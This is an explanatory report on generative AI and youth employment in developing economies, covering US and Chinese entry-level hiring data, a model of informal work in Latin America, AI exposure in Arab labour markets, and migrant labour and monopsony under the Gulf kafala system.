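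Not all of the 780 million will be unemployed. Some young people will study or look after children, and others will take over the jobs of people who retire. If, for example, 60 per cent of the 1.2 billion want work, there will be 720 million job seekers. If 200 million older workers retire and the 420 million jobs are in addition to the ones they leave, there will be 620 million openings and a shortage of 100 million. The bank does not explain there whether it counts new jobs in this way, so comparing 1.2 billion young people with 420 million jobs gives only a rough idea of the shortage.

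AI can explain only a small part of the shortage. The World Bank considers 4.5 per cent of existing jobs at risk from generative AI. If AI prevented the same share of the 420 million new jobs, about 19 million would not be created. The share could be higher for new jobs, which probably include more office work, but tripling it would still give only 57 million. Slower growth may matter more. Chrimes and colleagues calculate that the sustainable growth rate of developing economies has fallen from 6 per cent a year in the 2000s to just over 4 per cent in the 2020s.

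East Asia absorbed a cohort of almost 350 million young people in the decade to 1988, and its economies grew rapidly. It absorbed them partly by exporting labour-intensive goods, which robots may now make harder to do. The countries with the largest cohorts today are also poorer and more indebted than other regions were at the same stage. AI adds to their difficulties mainly by threatening the office jobs that the most educated young people hope to get.

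### Entry-level jobs in the United States

AI helped the least experienced agents most in the customer-support trial, but it may also lead employers to hire fewer novices. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, for firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month, and sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment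 in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

The gap in young people's hiring rates between exposed and other jobs widened after 2022, while the rate at which they left exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs. Base pay hardly changed. Employment losses were greatest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

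Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and weaker at knowledge that comes from practice. Employers may also lose their reason to train beginners. Suppose a trainee bookkeeper costs $300 a month and makes entries worth $250 to the firm. The firm accepts a loss of $600 over the first year because it expects her to be useful later. If software can make the same entries for $60 a month, her work is worth $60 and the first-year loss rises to $2,880. The firm may then prefer to hire someone already trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be no trained workers to hire.

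Critics have questioned whether AI caused the American decline. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* argues that if ChatGPT were the cause, each group of graduates should have started getting a smaller share of exposed jobs only after its launch, but the deterioration began earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before 2022. They estimate that the relative position of the most exposed jobs has fallen by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, of which 13 points reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 points took these jobs well below their 2018 and 2019 position, which a fading boom would not explain.

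Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but the gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller estimate is only marginally significant, and it is not significant in a second sample. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better one. But if AI hurts graduates because it replaces what they learned, the smaller estimate leaves out part of AI's effect.

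The sample may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed fifths, since ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration.

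Rising interest rates are a weaker explanation, because controlling for them barely changes the estimate. A general slowdown in hiring could matter more. Economists cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* argue that when firms recruit less, beginners lose the most, even if no employer is trying to replace them.

Other researchers find no harm. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in the more exposed occupations while unemployment there barely changed, and cites a Danish survey that found no significant effect on earnings or hours. These results conflict with the payroll data less than they seem to, because earnings data cover only people who have jobs, and official statistics usually assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who has never worked would therefore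 not raise unemployment in any occupation.

The payroll data show that large American employers have hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. AI probably caused some of that decline, but how much is uncertain.

### Entry-level jobs in China

China is a closer comparison for other middle-income countries. A study of online job postings there from 2018 to 2024, described by the World Bank, found that generative AI had displaced a noticeable amount of work. Displacement was greatest among entry-level posts, high-wage posts and highly educated workers, particularly in larger and richer cities. Entry-level jobs can also be high-wage, since a junior analyst at a Shanghai bank, for example, earns far more than an experienced cook.

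A separate analysis by Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin, reported in China Daily (Li, 2025), found that job postings fell more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations more exposed to language models. Editing and translation scored 0.89 on the exposure index, and human resources, administration, finance and law scored 0.68. This is a simple correlation, and the Chinese economy had other troubles in those years. Youth unemployment passed 20 per cent in June 2023, according to the World Bank. That was only seven months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for AI to have been the main cause.

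Researchers at ShanghaiTech University are also building a database of Chinese job tasks from online advertisements. According to Yicai Global, they think that jobs asking for one to three years' experience are under pressure but that no systemic unemployment crisis will follow. They see employers looking instead for people who can use AI and take final responsibility for the result. New graduates find it hard to show that they can take that responsibility.

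The results from China suggest that wages below American levels do not protect junior office work. But pay in Shanghai is far above pay in Cairo or Nairobi, and China has its own large AI industry, so the results are weaker evidence about countries where clerks earn much less and employers have been slower to adopt AI.

### How far the evidence applies to poorer countries

Most young people in poorer countries do not compete for high-skill service jobs. According to the World Bank, high-skill services employ only 6 to 10 per cent of workers in upper-middle-income countries and no more than 4 per cent in poorer ones. The least educated workers are the least exposed to AI, which affects them mainly through its effects on other people. For example, a young man who left school at 14 to work on a building site in Lagos does not have a job that is exposed to AI.

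Graduates are in a different position, because a junior accountant in Tunis or Dhaka does much the same work as one in Chicago, and employers can buy the same software. But up to mid-2025, postings for entry-level jobs exposed to AI slowed in South Asia, with no clear effect across developing countries as a whole. American and Chinese results are therefore most likely to apply to employers with foreign clients and to large firms in big cities.

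A less noticed American finding may be more relevant outside the United States. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, employment in the most exposed jobs fell relative to less exposed jobs for workers up to age 30, not only the youngest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience protects workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. Exposed jobs that often need no degree include bank teller, file clerk, bookkeeper and receptionist. In poorer countries, these are among the better jobs open to people who finished secondary school.

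Graduates who cannot find graduate jobs may also displace less educated workers. Suppose 20 graduates fail to find bank jobs and become shop supervisors. Their employers may prefer them to 20 secondary-school leavers, who then become market traders. The school leavers would end up in worse work even though AI had replaced nobody in the shops, and job postings for shop supervisors would not change.

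### Waiting, informal work and migration

Young people who do not get formal jobs can wait for one, work informally or leave the country. Their choice depends largely on what their families can afford.

According to the World Bank, more than a fifth of people under 30 with post-secondary qualifications in low- and lower-middle-income countries are unemployed, a much higher rate than among those with a basic education. The Bank also estimates that almost three in four workers aged 25 to 29 in Sub-Saharan Africa are self-employed or in temporary jobs. People from poor families cannot afford to be unemployed, since few poor countries pay unemployment benefits to people who have never worked.

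Waiting for a formal job can be a sensible choice for a graduate whose parents will support her. Suppose a formal job pays $300 a month and informal work pays $100. A year of waiting costs her $1,200 in lost earnings, while a formal job that lasts ten years would earn her $24,000 more than informal work. Ignoring interest, waiting is worthwhile if it raises her chance of getting a formal job by more than 5 percentage points. If AI cuts that increase from 20 points to 10, she should still wait. Fewer formal vacancies can therefore raise the number of unemployed graduates for years before many of them give up and take informal work.

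World Bank president Ajay Banga has warned that too few new jobs could lead to social unrest and illegal migration, GovInsider reports. No study described here links AI to migration, and the effect is hard to predict. Migrants need money for travel and often for a visa, and the poorest people rarely have that money. Graduates can more easily leave, but a young accountant who moves to the United States would face the same decline in entry-level hiring. She might more easily find work in care or another job that AI can't yet do, and earn more than at home while using little of her training.

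### A model of cheaper AI and informal work

Most people who cannot wait or leave take informal work. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, model how a fall in the price of AI might change the amount of informal work. They use a type of model that is common in central banks and traces how a whole economy responds over time to an unexpected change. They fit it to a typical Latin American country.

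Formal firms combine machinery K with a bundle Z, which is made up of formal labour L_F and AI services M bought from abroad:

Y_F = A_F · K^α · Z^(1−α)

Z = [θ · M^ρ + (1−θ) · L_F^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y_F is formal output, A_F is productivity, α is the weight of machinery, and θ is the weight of AI in the bundle. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms substitute AI for workers. If AI becomes 10 per cent cheaper and wages stay the same, firms use about 17 per cent more AI per formal worker when σ is 1.5, but only about 9 per cent more when σ is 0.8. Spending on AI therefore rises relative to the wage bill in the first case, which lowers labour's share, and falls slightly in the second, which raises it.

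Informal firms use nothing but labour, L_I:

Y_I = A_I · L_I^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) is 0.65, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. If the number of street traders rises by 10 per cent and prices do not change, the last trader to join earns about 3 per cent less than before. Workers move freely between the two sectors until they earn the same in both, so when formal firms need fewer workers, those displaced move into informal work and earnings there adjust.

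At the start, half of all work is informal and θ is 0.1. The price of AI then falls by 1 per cent, and the table shows the total response over the next five years. The units are scaled, so only the signs and relative sizes mean much.

| Response over five years | AI replaces workers readily (σ = 1.5) | AI mostly assists workers (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
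| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

When AI can easily replace workers, formal employment shrinks and more people move into informal work. Wages still rise because cheaper AI lets formal firms produce more. This raises incomes, which increases demand for the haircuts, meals and repairs that informal workers sell. When AI mostly assists workers, formal firms hire more and wages rise almost four times as much.

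In the second case, which Montes-Rojas and colleagues present as AI expanding formal work, the number of formal jobs rises. But informal employment grows even more, because richer households buy more informal services and higher wages draw more people into work. On these figures, the informal share of employment would rise slightly in both cases.

Substitution between AI and workers alone would reduce formal employment once σ exceeds 1. In the full model, formal employment falls only above about 1.35, because formal firms that save on AI also expand and buy more machinery, which makes workers more valuable. The threshold also depends on how easily consumers switch between formal and informal goods. If they switch easily, say from a market stall to a supermarket, it rises to about 1.88. If they buy the two kinds of goods together, formal employment can fall even at values of σ that would otherwise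 favour it.

The effect on formal employment also depends on why firms adopt AI. If managers shift towards AI even though its price has not dropped, perhaps to follow a fashion, formal employment falls sharply when σ is high. This is because firms replace staff without the savings that would have let them grow.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody has directly estimated σ for AI in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues infer a range of 0.8 to 1.6 from studies of job exposure, which includes their threshold of 1.35. Their model can therefore explain why AI might expand either formal or informal work, but cannot predict which. The outcome probably differs between workplaces such as call centres and hospitals.

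The model is also an approximation that works best for small changes. It simulates a 1 per cent fall in AI prices, of which only about an eighth remains after five years. Actual AI prices have fallen far more and are unlikely to recover.

The model lets workers move freely between the formal and informal sectors, which makes the losses look milder than they would be. Since both sectors pay the same wage, a clerk who becomes a street trader loses no pay, and the model leaves out the loss of her contract, pension and sick leave. It has no unemployment, so it omits graduates who wait for formal jobs, and no age groups, so it cannot show whether beginners lose more than experienced staff. It also treats everyone as one household, so it cannot show who gains from higher average wages. Finally, it assumes that informal firms cannot use AI at all, including chatbots on a phone.

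### Evidence that automation leads to informal work

Latin American data support part of the model. Studies cited by Montes-Rojas and colleagues find that formal workers there are more exposed to AI than informal ones. One estimates that 26 to 38 per cent of the region's jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only 2 to 5 per cent are at serious risk of automation. If AI destroys jobs in the region, most of them would be formal, and many of the workers who lose them would move into informal work.

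The closest direct evidence is de Souza's 2025 study, which used official software registers and measures of task exposure to estimate how new technology affected local labour markets in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues report that it found a fall in formal employment and a rise in informal employment, as their model does when AI readily replaces workers. When they convert de Souza's estimates to the model's units, formal employment falls by 0.2 to 0.5 and informal employment rises by 0.4 to 0.8. Their simulated rise of 0.55 is within that range, but their simulated fall of 0.1 is half the smallest estimate, so the model may understate the loss of formal jobs. The comparison is rough because de Souza's estimates describe particular places and the model describes a whole country.

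Similarly, some less skilled workers in East Asia moved into informal work as older technologies spread. Neither case covers generative AI or shows what happened to young people who would have taken the lost formal jobs.

Montes-Rojas and colleagues recommend stronger unemployment insurance for workers displaced by AI, but warn that schemes covering only formal workers may miss those who end up in informal jobs. Young first-time job seekers are even less likely to be covered, because most such schemes pay people who have lost a formal job.

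## Arab middle-income economies: Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia

Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia educate many more young people than formal employers hire. Youth unemployment is above 25 to 30 per cent in parts of the Arab region and highest among the educated. Governments provide a large share of secure jobs, so many graduates wait for a public post. Much of the remaining work is informal, and few women have paid jobs.

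Regional figures come from the ILO's *Navigating the digital and artificial intelligence revolution in Arab labour markets* (2025), which covers 12 countries, including Jordan but not Egypt, Morocco or Tunisia. In the six countries outside the Gulf, 32 per cent of working-age people had a job in 2024, and 16.5 per cent of the labour force was unemployed. Across all 12 countries, 46.5 per cent of employment was informal. A third of young people, or 11.6 million, were not in work, education or training. The labour force included 19.2 per cent of women and 73.6 per cent of men, the widest gap in the world.

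About half of employed women in Egypt, Jordan and four other Arab countries work in education, health and public jobs, according to UN Women's *Women’s Employment at Risk in the Arab States*.

The public payroll is large, and the World Bank finds that public administration has more tasks that generative AI could automate or assist than other sectors do, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. But a ministry has less reason than a firm to replace its clerks, because governments also use public jobs to support families. A government short of money is more likely to stop recruiting than to dismiss staff, so graduates waiting for a public post would bear the losses.

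### Exposed jobs in Egypt, Jordan and Tunisia

*How Exposed Are Workers in MENA to AI?* (AlAzzawi and Hlasny, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI and jobs in these countries. (MENA stands for the Middle East and North Africa.) It uses national labour surveys to match the occupations of workers aged 16 to 64 with published AI exposure scores. The surveys date from 2018 and 2023 in Egypt, 2010 and 2016 in Jordan, and 2014, 2022 and 2023 in Tunisia. They do not cover Morocco, so there is no comparable estimate for it.

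They used the Felten index, which covers many kinds of AI; the ILO index, which covers generative AI; and the IMF researchers' version of the Felten index, which lowers the scores of jobs with high complementarity. The table gives average scores on the ILO index, which runs from 0.09 for bricklayers to 0.70 for data-entry clerks.

| Average exposure to generative AI | Egypt, 2023 | Jordan, 2016 | Tunisia, 2023 |
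|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.271 | 0.286 | 0.265 |
| Women | 0.293 | 0.322 | 0.280 |
| Men | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.258 |
| Aged 15–29 | 0.259 | 0.275 | 0.258 |
| Aged 30–65 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.266 |
| Formal workers | 0.319 | 0.306 | 0.283 |
| Informal workers | 0.244 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Urban workers | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.282 |
| Rural workers | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.218 |

Jordan has the highest average exposure and Tunisia the lowest, but the difference is only 0.021. The gap between formal and informal workers in Egypt is more than three times as large. Whether an Arab worker has a contract is therefore a better indicator of exposure than which of the three countries the worker lives in.

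Average scores do not show whether AI is likely to replace or assist workers, so AlAzzawi and Hlasny also sorted jobs into three groups: low exposure, high exposure with high complementarity, and high exposure with low complementarity. They counted a job as highly exposed if its Felten score was above the median. Jordan had the largest share of highly exposed jobs, but most of these had high complementarity. In Egypt, 25 per cent of employment in 2023 was in highly exposed jobs with low complementarity, the group most at risk of replacement. Tunisia had the smallest share in that group.

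Jordan ranks first largely because so many of its workers are professionals or work in sales and services. Tunisia has more people in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, which AI affects little. Egypt has many farmers and craft workers, but managers, professionals, technicians and clerks together hold more than a third of its jobs.

Egypt's industry averages for 2018 show which industries combine high exposure with low protection. Complementarity ranges from 0.31 for people who cut and trim materials by hand to 0.78 for oral surgeons.

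| Industry in Egypt, 2018 | Exposure to generative AI | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 0.464 | 0.522 |
| Finance and insurance | 0.453 | 0.511 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 0.358 | 0.562 |
| Public administration | 0.335 | 0.567 |
| Education | 0.308 | 0.615 |
| Health and social work | 0.301 | 0.571 |
| Manufacturing | 0.237 | 0.522 |
| Agriculture | 0.183 | 0.557 |
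| Construction | 0.179 | 0.608 |

Information and finance firms, which many graduates hope to join, have the highest exposure to AI and some of the lowest complementarity with it. Factory workers also have low complementarity, but generative AI can do little of their work. Many Arab women work in teaching and health, where exposure is moderate and workers have more protection.

### Women, graduates and formal workers

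Women in all three countries are more likely than men to have highly exposed jobs, whichever index AlAzzawi and Hlasny use. Clerical jobs are a small share of total employment, but many women hold them. Clerical work is also the only major occupation group whose exposure rises when the index accounts for complementarity.

The regressions seem to contradict the finding that women are more exposed in Tunisia. After controlling for age, schooling, occupation group and industry, AlAzzawi and Hlasny find that women there are less likely than men to have highly exposed jobs with low complementarity. In Jordan women are more likely to have such jobs, though the difference roughly disappears among professionals, and in Egypt there is no clear difference. But these regressions compare women with men in the same broad occupation, so they leave out the main reason women are more exposed, which is that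 more of them are clerks. The comparison without controls is more useful to a government that wants to know who might lose a job.

The same problem probably explains an education result that AlAzzawi and Hlasny find surprising. Workers educated beyond secondary level are much more exposed in all three countries, even after adjusting for complementarity. In the regressions, however, education makes little difference except in Egypt, where it raises the chance of having a highly exposed job with low complementarity. A degree mostly affects exposure by getting someone an office job, so its effect largely disappears when a regression compares people who already have the same kind of job.

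Older workers are more common in the most exposed occupations. When AlAzzawi and Hlasny account for complementarity, workers aged 15 to 29 also hold many of the moderately exposed jobs, especially in Tunisia. Young Tunisians' jobs have an average complementarity of 0.542, compared with 0.570 for older workers. The figures leave out graduates still waiting for a first office job, so they probably understate how much young people depend on exposed work.

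In every survey, formal workers (those with a contract or social insurance) are far more likely than informal workers to be highly exposed to AI. In these countries, as in Latin America, AI therefore threatens formal jobs, which are scarce.

### Problems with the country ranking

Jordan's most recent survey dates from 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. The country has since become one of the better connected in the region, scoring 84.9 out of 100 on an international index of digital access in 2024, above the world average of 74.8. Its AI preparedness score is slightly higher than Kuwait's, according to the ILO. Jordanian offices probably use computers for more of their work now, so the 2016 figures may understate the exposure of jobs there.

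Tunisia's place at the bottom depends on which survey we use. In 2014, 24 per cent of its workers were in the most exposed fifth of occupations on the Felten index, which would put it above Jordan, at about 20 per cent in 2016. By 2022 Tunisia's share had fallen to 15 per cent. AlAzzawi and Hlasny suspect that the fall reflects a change of survey more than a real change in the work Tunisians do.

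The gap between Egypt and Jordan also depends on the index used. On the Felten index, 16 to 18 per cent of Egyptian workers were in the most exposed fifth of occupations, only slightly less than in Jordan. On the ILO index, the share was below 10 per cent in Egypt and about 25 per cent in Jordan.

After the adjustment for complementarity, Egypt overtakes Jordan and has the largest combined share of workers with high or moderately high exposure. This result is weaker than it looks, because complementarity affects it more than exposure does. The adjustment needs positive scores, so it uses a shifted version of the Felten index, on which the 2018 averages for Egyptian industries all lie between 5.6 and 6.5. Egyptians who work in private households, for example, have an average exposure of 5.57, compared with 6.37 for those in education. Low complementarity cuts the household workers' score by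 about 19 per cent, while high complementarity cuts the education workers' score by about 31 per cent. Although a chatbot cannot clean a house, household workers end up with the higher adjusted score, 4.50 against 4.40.

The split between high and low complementarity avoids this problem because it accounts for exposure first. But its cut-off is the median for each country in each year, so the same occupation could count as highly exposed in Tunisia but not in Jordan. This makes the shares hard to compare across countries.

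All three indices use task lists from richer countries, so they probably overstate exposure in the three Arab countries. Formal, educated office workers are the most exposed in every survey and on every index, so this finding is more reliable than the ranking of the countries.

### Estimates for the wider region

The ILO estimates that generative AI could replace 2.2 per cent of jobs in its 12 Arab States, or about 1.2 million, and assist 14.6 per cent, or almost 8 million.

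| Share of jobs in the 12 Arab States (%) | AI could replace | AI could assist |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 2.2 | 14.6 |
| Men | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Women | 5.3 | 22.7 |
| Young people | 2.0 | 12.7 |
| Adults | 2.3 | 14.9 |

Women face more than three times the risk of replacement that men do. The gap is wider among the young, at 5.9 per cent for women and 1.2 per cent for men. Men still hold more of the jobs at risk, 0.7 million against 0.5 million, because so few women work. The region also has the world's highest share of women's jobs that AI could assist, mainly because many employed women there are teachers, nurses and other workers who deal with people face to face.

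These averages are a poor guide to Arab countries outside the Gulf. More than half of the region's workers (31.6 million of 59.2 million) are in the Gulf states, which have much higher incomes and many migrant workers. The ILO expects the Gulf to be more exposed than its poorer neighbours.

Other estimates are much larger. AlAzzawi and Hlasny report IMF findings that about a third of jobs in Egypt, Iran, Jordan and Tunisia are substantially exposed, and that AI is often more likely to replace workers in these jobs than to assist them, because complementarity is low. In 2026 the ILO published a report with the United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), whose members include Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia. According to Digital Watch's *International Labour Organization warns AI could reshape labour markets*, the ILO's regional director, Ruba Jaradat, said generative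 AI could displace or assist workers in nearly a quarter of occupations.

| Countries | What the estimate counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Arab States | Jobs in which AI could do most tasks | 2.2% |
| 12 Arab States | Jobs in which AI could do some tasks | 14.6% |
| Egypt, 2023 | Above-median exposure and low complementarity | 25% |
| Egypt, Iran, Jordan and Tunisia | Substantially exposed jobs | about 33% |
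| Arab region | Occupations AI could displace or assist | almost 25% |

Differences between countries can explain only part of this variation, and much of the rest comes from the cut-off each study uses. The ILO counts a job as replaceable only if generative AI could do most of its tasks, whereas AlAzzawi and Hlasny count every job with above-median exposure to any kind of AI and below-median complementarity. Workers in Egyptian commerce are especially likely to meet this second definition. A shop worker in Alexandria who serves customers and stacks shelves could therefore be among the 25 per cent but not the 2.2 per cent, and a chatbot is unlikely to replace her soon.

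The ILO's estimate for the Arab States also uses its 2023 method, which it has since changed. The 2023 method put just over 5 per cent of jobs in high-income countries at high risk of automation. The World Bank's 2026 figures, which use the newer ILO index, put the share at 14.2 per cent. If the Arab share rose in proportion, it would be about 6 per cent instead of 2.2 per cent. This is a rough guide, because the newer method would not affect every occupation equally. The older method also set aside a group of jobs, about 9 per cent of employment worldwide, in which AI could either replace or assist workers as it improves.

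Most Arab workers face larger threats than AI over the next few years. UN Women cites a United Nations estimate that the 2026 Middle East crisis puts up to 3.6 million jobs at risk across the Arab States, three times as many as the ILO thinks generative AI could replace in the 12 countries it studied. The crisis will also make the effect of AI harder to measure, since a bank in Amman that stops recruiting this year may be reacting to the crisis or to AI.

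### Scenarios for 2035

The ILO and the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics estimated how digital investment might change employment in the ILO's 12 Arab States by 2035. One scenario assumes that broadband reaches at least 90 per cent of people by 2030, and the other adds investment in AI to that expansion. The table compares both with a baseline in which current trends continue.

| Difference from the baseline in 2035 | Broadband only | Broadband and AI |
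|---|---|---|
| Output (billions of 2010 dollars) | +4.6 | +14.1 |
| Jobs | +185,900 | +118,400 |

The AI scenario includes the broadband expansion, so the difference between the two columns is the effect of AI itself. AI adds $9.5 billion to output but leaves about 67,500 fewer jobs than broadband alone. The ILO presents both scenarios as good for employment and warns against concluding that broadband alone would be enough, because countries that do not adopt AI could lose competitiveness. That may be true, but in the model AI still reduces employment up to 2035.

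All these effects are small. The 118,400 extra jobs are 0.2 per cent of the region's employment and less than 2 per cent of the number of people unemployed in 2024. The estimates also depend on generous assumptions. The model assumes that countries outside the Gulf invest half as much in AI, relative to GDP, as the Gulf states do, and that governments borrow most of the money and start repaying it only after 2035. The scenario therefore includes the jobs that the spending creates but not the later cost of the debt. This cost could be considerable for a country such as Jordan, which lacks the Gulf states' oil revenue.

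In the model, employment with AI is lower than in the baseline until 2028. By 2035, construction and transport have gained the most jobs, while public services, retail and basic manufacturing have lost some. Men therefore gain jobs overall, while women lose them, mainly in clerical work. The model also predicts that workers aged 15 to 24 will benefit most, because they move into new technology jobs. This is one of its least convincing results, given American and Chinese evidence on entry-level hiring.

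The ESCWA and ILO report has three scenarios for 2035, which depend heavily on government policy. As Digital Watch describes them, the first combines rapid growth from AI with large investments in retraining. In the second, adoption is just as rapid but social protection is weak, and many lower- and middle-skilled workers lose their jobs. The third combines slower adoption with coordinated reform. The report forecasts new jobs in health care, education, logistics, tourism and digital services. It also finds a mismatch of 40 to 70 per cent in some countries between the skills schools teach and those employers want. Retraining alone won't help a graduate whose local employers have no vacancies, so the first scenario also depends on growth creating enough jobs.

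### Exported services

Many local employers are not yet ready to replace clerks with AI. The World Bank's survey of firms in Jordan and five other developing countries found that more than three-quarters of them use messaging apps, social media and standard office software, but only about three in ten workers use a computer every day. AI's weaknesses in Arabic and its dialects have also given clerks some protection, but this is fading. In 2025, for example, a research institute in Abu Dhabi launched Falcon Arabic, a language model built for Arabic.

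Call centres and software companies that serve foreign clients have less protection. The World Bank expects Egypt's export-linked jobs to grow with AI, but warns that displacement could be substantial in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco because they are hubs for exported services.

Both predictions could be right if Egypt takes work from more expensive countries while the total amount of work shrinks. Suppose AI cuts the number of calls companies send abroad by 30 per cent, and Egypt's share rises from 2 to 3 per cent. Egyptian call centres would then handle 5 per cent more calls. If their share stayed at 2 per cent, they would lose 30 per cent of their calls.

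Egypt's low wages give it a reasonable chance of gaining that share. If a call centre in Cairo charges $5 an hour, the bottom of the offshore range, and its agents spend 20 minutes of each paid hour on calls, the client pays $0.25 per productive minute. An AI agent that costs $0.15 a minute and takes every call first would save the client money only if it resolved more than 60 per cent of calls. For a centre that charges $0.50 per productive minute, the threshold is 30 per cent. Clients therefore have more reason to automate work in the more expensive centre, or to move it to Cairo. But Egypt's advantage could disappear within a few years, since the threshold in Cairo would drop to 28 per cent if the price of AI fell to $0.07 a minute.

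Better machine translation could hurt call centres in Morocco and Tunisia but help those in Egypt. Moroccan and Tunisian centres sell mainly to French-speaking customers, and few other low-wage countries have as many French speakers. Better translation would weaken that advantage by letting a company in Lyon use agents who speak no French. The same tools could help Egyptian centres win clients whose languages few of their staff speak.

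The warning about displacement has stronger support because hiring for similar work has already slowed in South Asia, and Egypt's information and finance industries have high exposure and low protection on average. As in India, export growth would not guarantee more jobs for beginners. Egypt's industry is smaller and could still add jobs for a time, most likely for experienced staff who handle difficult calls or manage clients.

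Jordan's position is the hardest to judge. Its 2016 survey suggests that most of its highly exposed jobs have high complementarity, but it does not show how many people call centres and software companies employ now. If Jordan's exporters mostly write software and advise clients, AI may assist their staff. Those that answer simple calls face the same pressure as call centres in Manila, and they lack the advantage of Egypt's very low wages.

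## The Gulf states and migrant labour

Unlike Egypt and Jordan, the Gulf states have oil revenue, reliable power and enough money to buy almost any machine on the market. Firms in other rich countries automate partly because their workers are expensive. But Gulf employers recruit builders, cleaners and drivers from countries where people earn far less, so manual labour stays cheap however rich the Gulf states become.

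### Rich countries with low wages

Around 2019, foreigners held more than 70 per cent of all jobs in the Gulf, according to Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan's *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes* (2021). They held 75 per cent of jobs in Saudi Arabia, more than 80 per cent in Kuwait and Oman, and almost 95 per cent in Qatar. The share was higher in private firms, at over 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

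Gulf governments share their oil revenue partly by giving citizens secure public jobs, which offer better pay, shorter hours and better pensions than private ones. Peck (2017) reports in *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* that 60 per cent of employed Saudis worked for the state in 2011. Official unemployment among Saudis aged 20 to 25 was 40 per cent that year.

Nationals and foreigners also earn very different wages. Alkhowaiter (2021), in *Exploring the rising workforce participation among Saudi women*, put the average foreign wage in Saudi private firms at about $400 a month in 2020. A Saudi on the effective minimum wage earned 3,000 riyals, or $800, a month. According to Cortés and colleagues, that minimum was about 3.5 times the median foreign wage, which implies a median of about $230. The average is higher because it includes some well-paid foreign engineers and managers.

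Immigration also breaks the link between age and labour scarcity. A Gulf state that runs short of young workers can issue more visas.

### How visas tied to one employer hold down pay

Under the *kafala*, or sponsorship, system, a foreign worker's right to stay depends on an employer. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, describe how this worked in the United Arab Emirates before 2011:

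1. A worker signed a three-year contract with one firm and received a visa on the strength of it.
2. When the contract ended, the worker could renew it, or join another firm if the old employer provided a "No-Objection Certificate".
3. Without a certificate or a renewal, the worker had to leave the country for at least six months.
4. The employer therefore had to offer only slightly more than the worker could expect from going home. It did not have to match what other firms in the Emirates would pay.

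Economists call this power over wages monopsony. In the textbook version, a firm that wants one more worker has to raise its wage, w, a little for everyone. The extra worker then costs w × (1 + 1/ε), where ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the firm's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 per cent. The firm hires until this cost equals MP, the value of what the extra worker produces, so

w / MP = ε / (1 + ε)

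The more easily workers can leave, the larger ε is and the closer their pay comes to the full value of what they produce. Naidu and colleagues estimate that firms in the Emirates paid workers about 56 per cent of the value they produced, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.3.

In January 2011 the government dropped the certificate requirement for workers whose contracts had expired. Naidu and colleagues matched the labour ministry's contract records with monthly payroll data from thousands of firms. Because contracts lasted three years regardless of the state of the economy, whether a worker's contract ended before or after the reform was largely a matter of chance.

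Workers whose contracts expired after the reform earned over 10 per cent more as a result. Their probability of leaving the Emirates in the month their contract ended fell by about 4 percentage points. Moves to other employers more than doubled but remained below 1 per cent a month, so most workers gained without changing employer, because they could threaten to move. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's research magazine, reports that less educated workers gained more.

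Naidu and colleagues calculate that the reform raised workers' share of what they produced to as much as 73 per cent. That is probably an upper limit, since a 10 per cent rise from 56 per cent gives only about 62 per cent.

People who had not yet migrated were worse off, because firms recruited fewer of them and paid new recruits less at the start. The fall in recruitment was less consistent across groups of firms than the fall in pay. The published version, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), reaches the same conclusions.

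### Why builders and cleaners compete well with machines

A driverless lorry system that cost $1,500 a month would save money where a driver costs $5,000, but not in a Gulf state where a driver costs $600. Temporary contracts also make it easier for employers to adjust their workforce. When a contractor finishes a tower, it can let its plasterers' contracts lapse and send them home, whereas it would go on paying for a plastering machine until the next project. Cleaning companies can likewise add or drop staff as they gain or lose buildings to clean. However, employers generally also pay for migrants' lodging, health insurance and travel.

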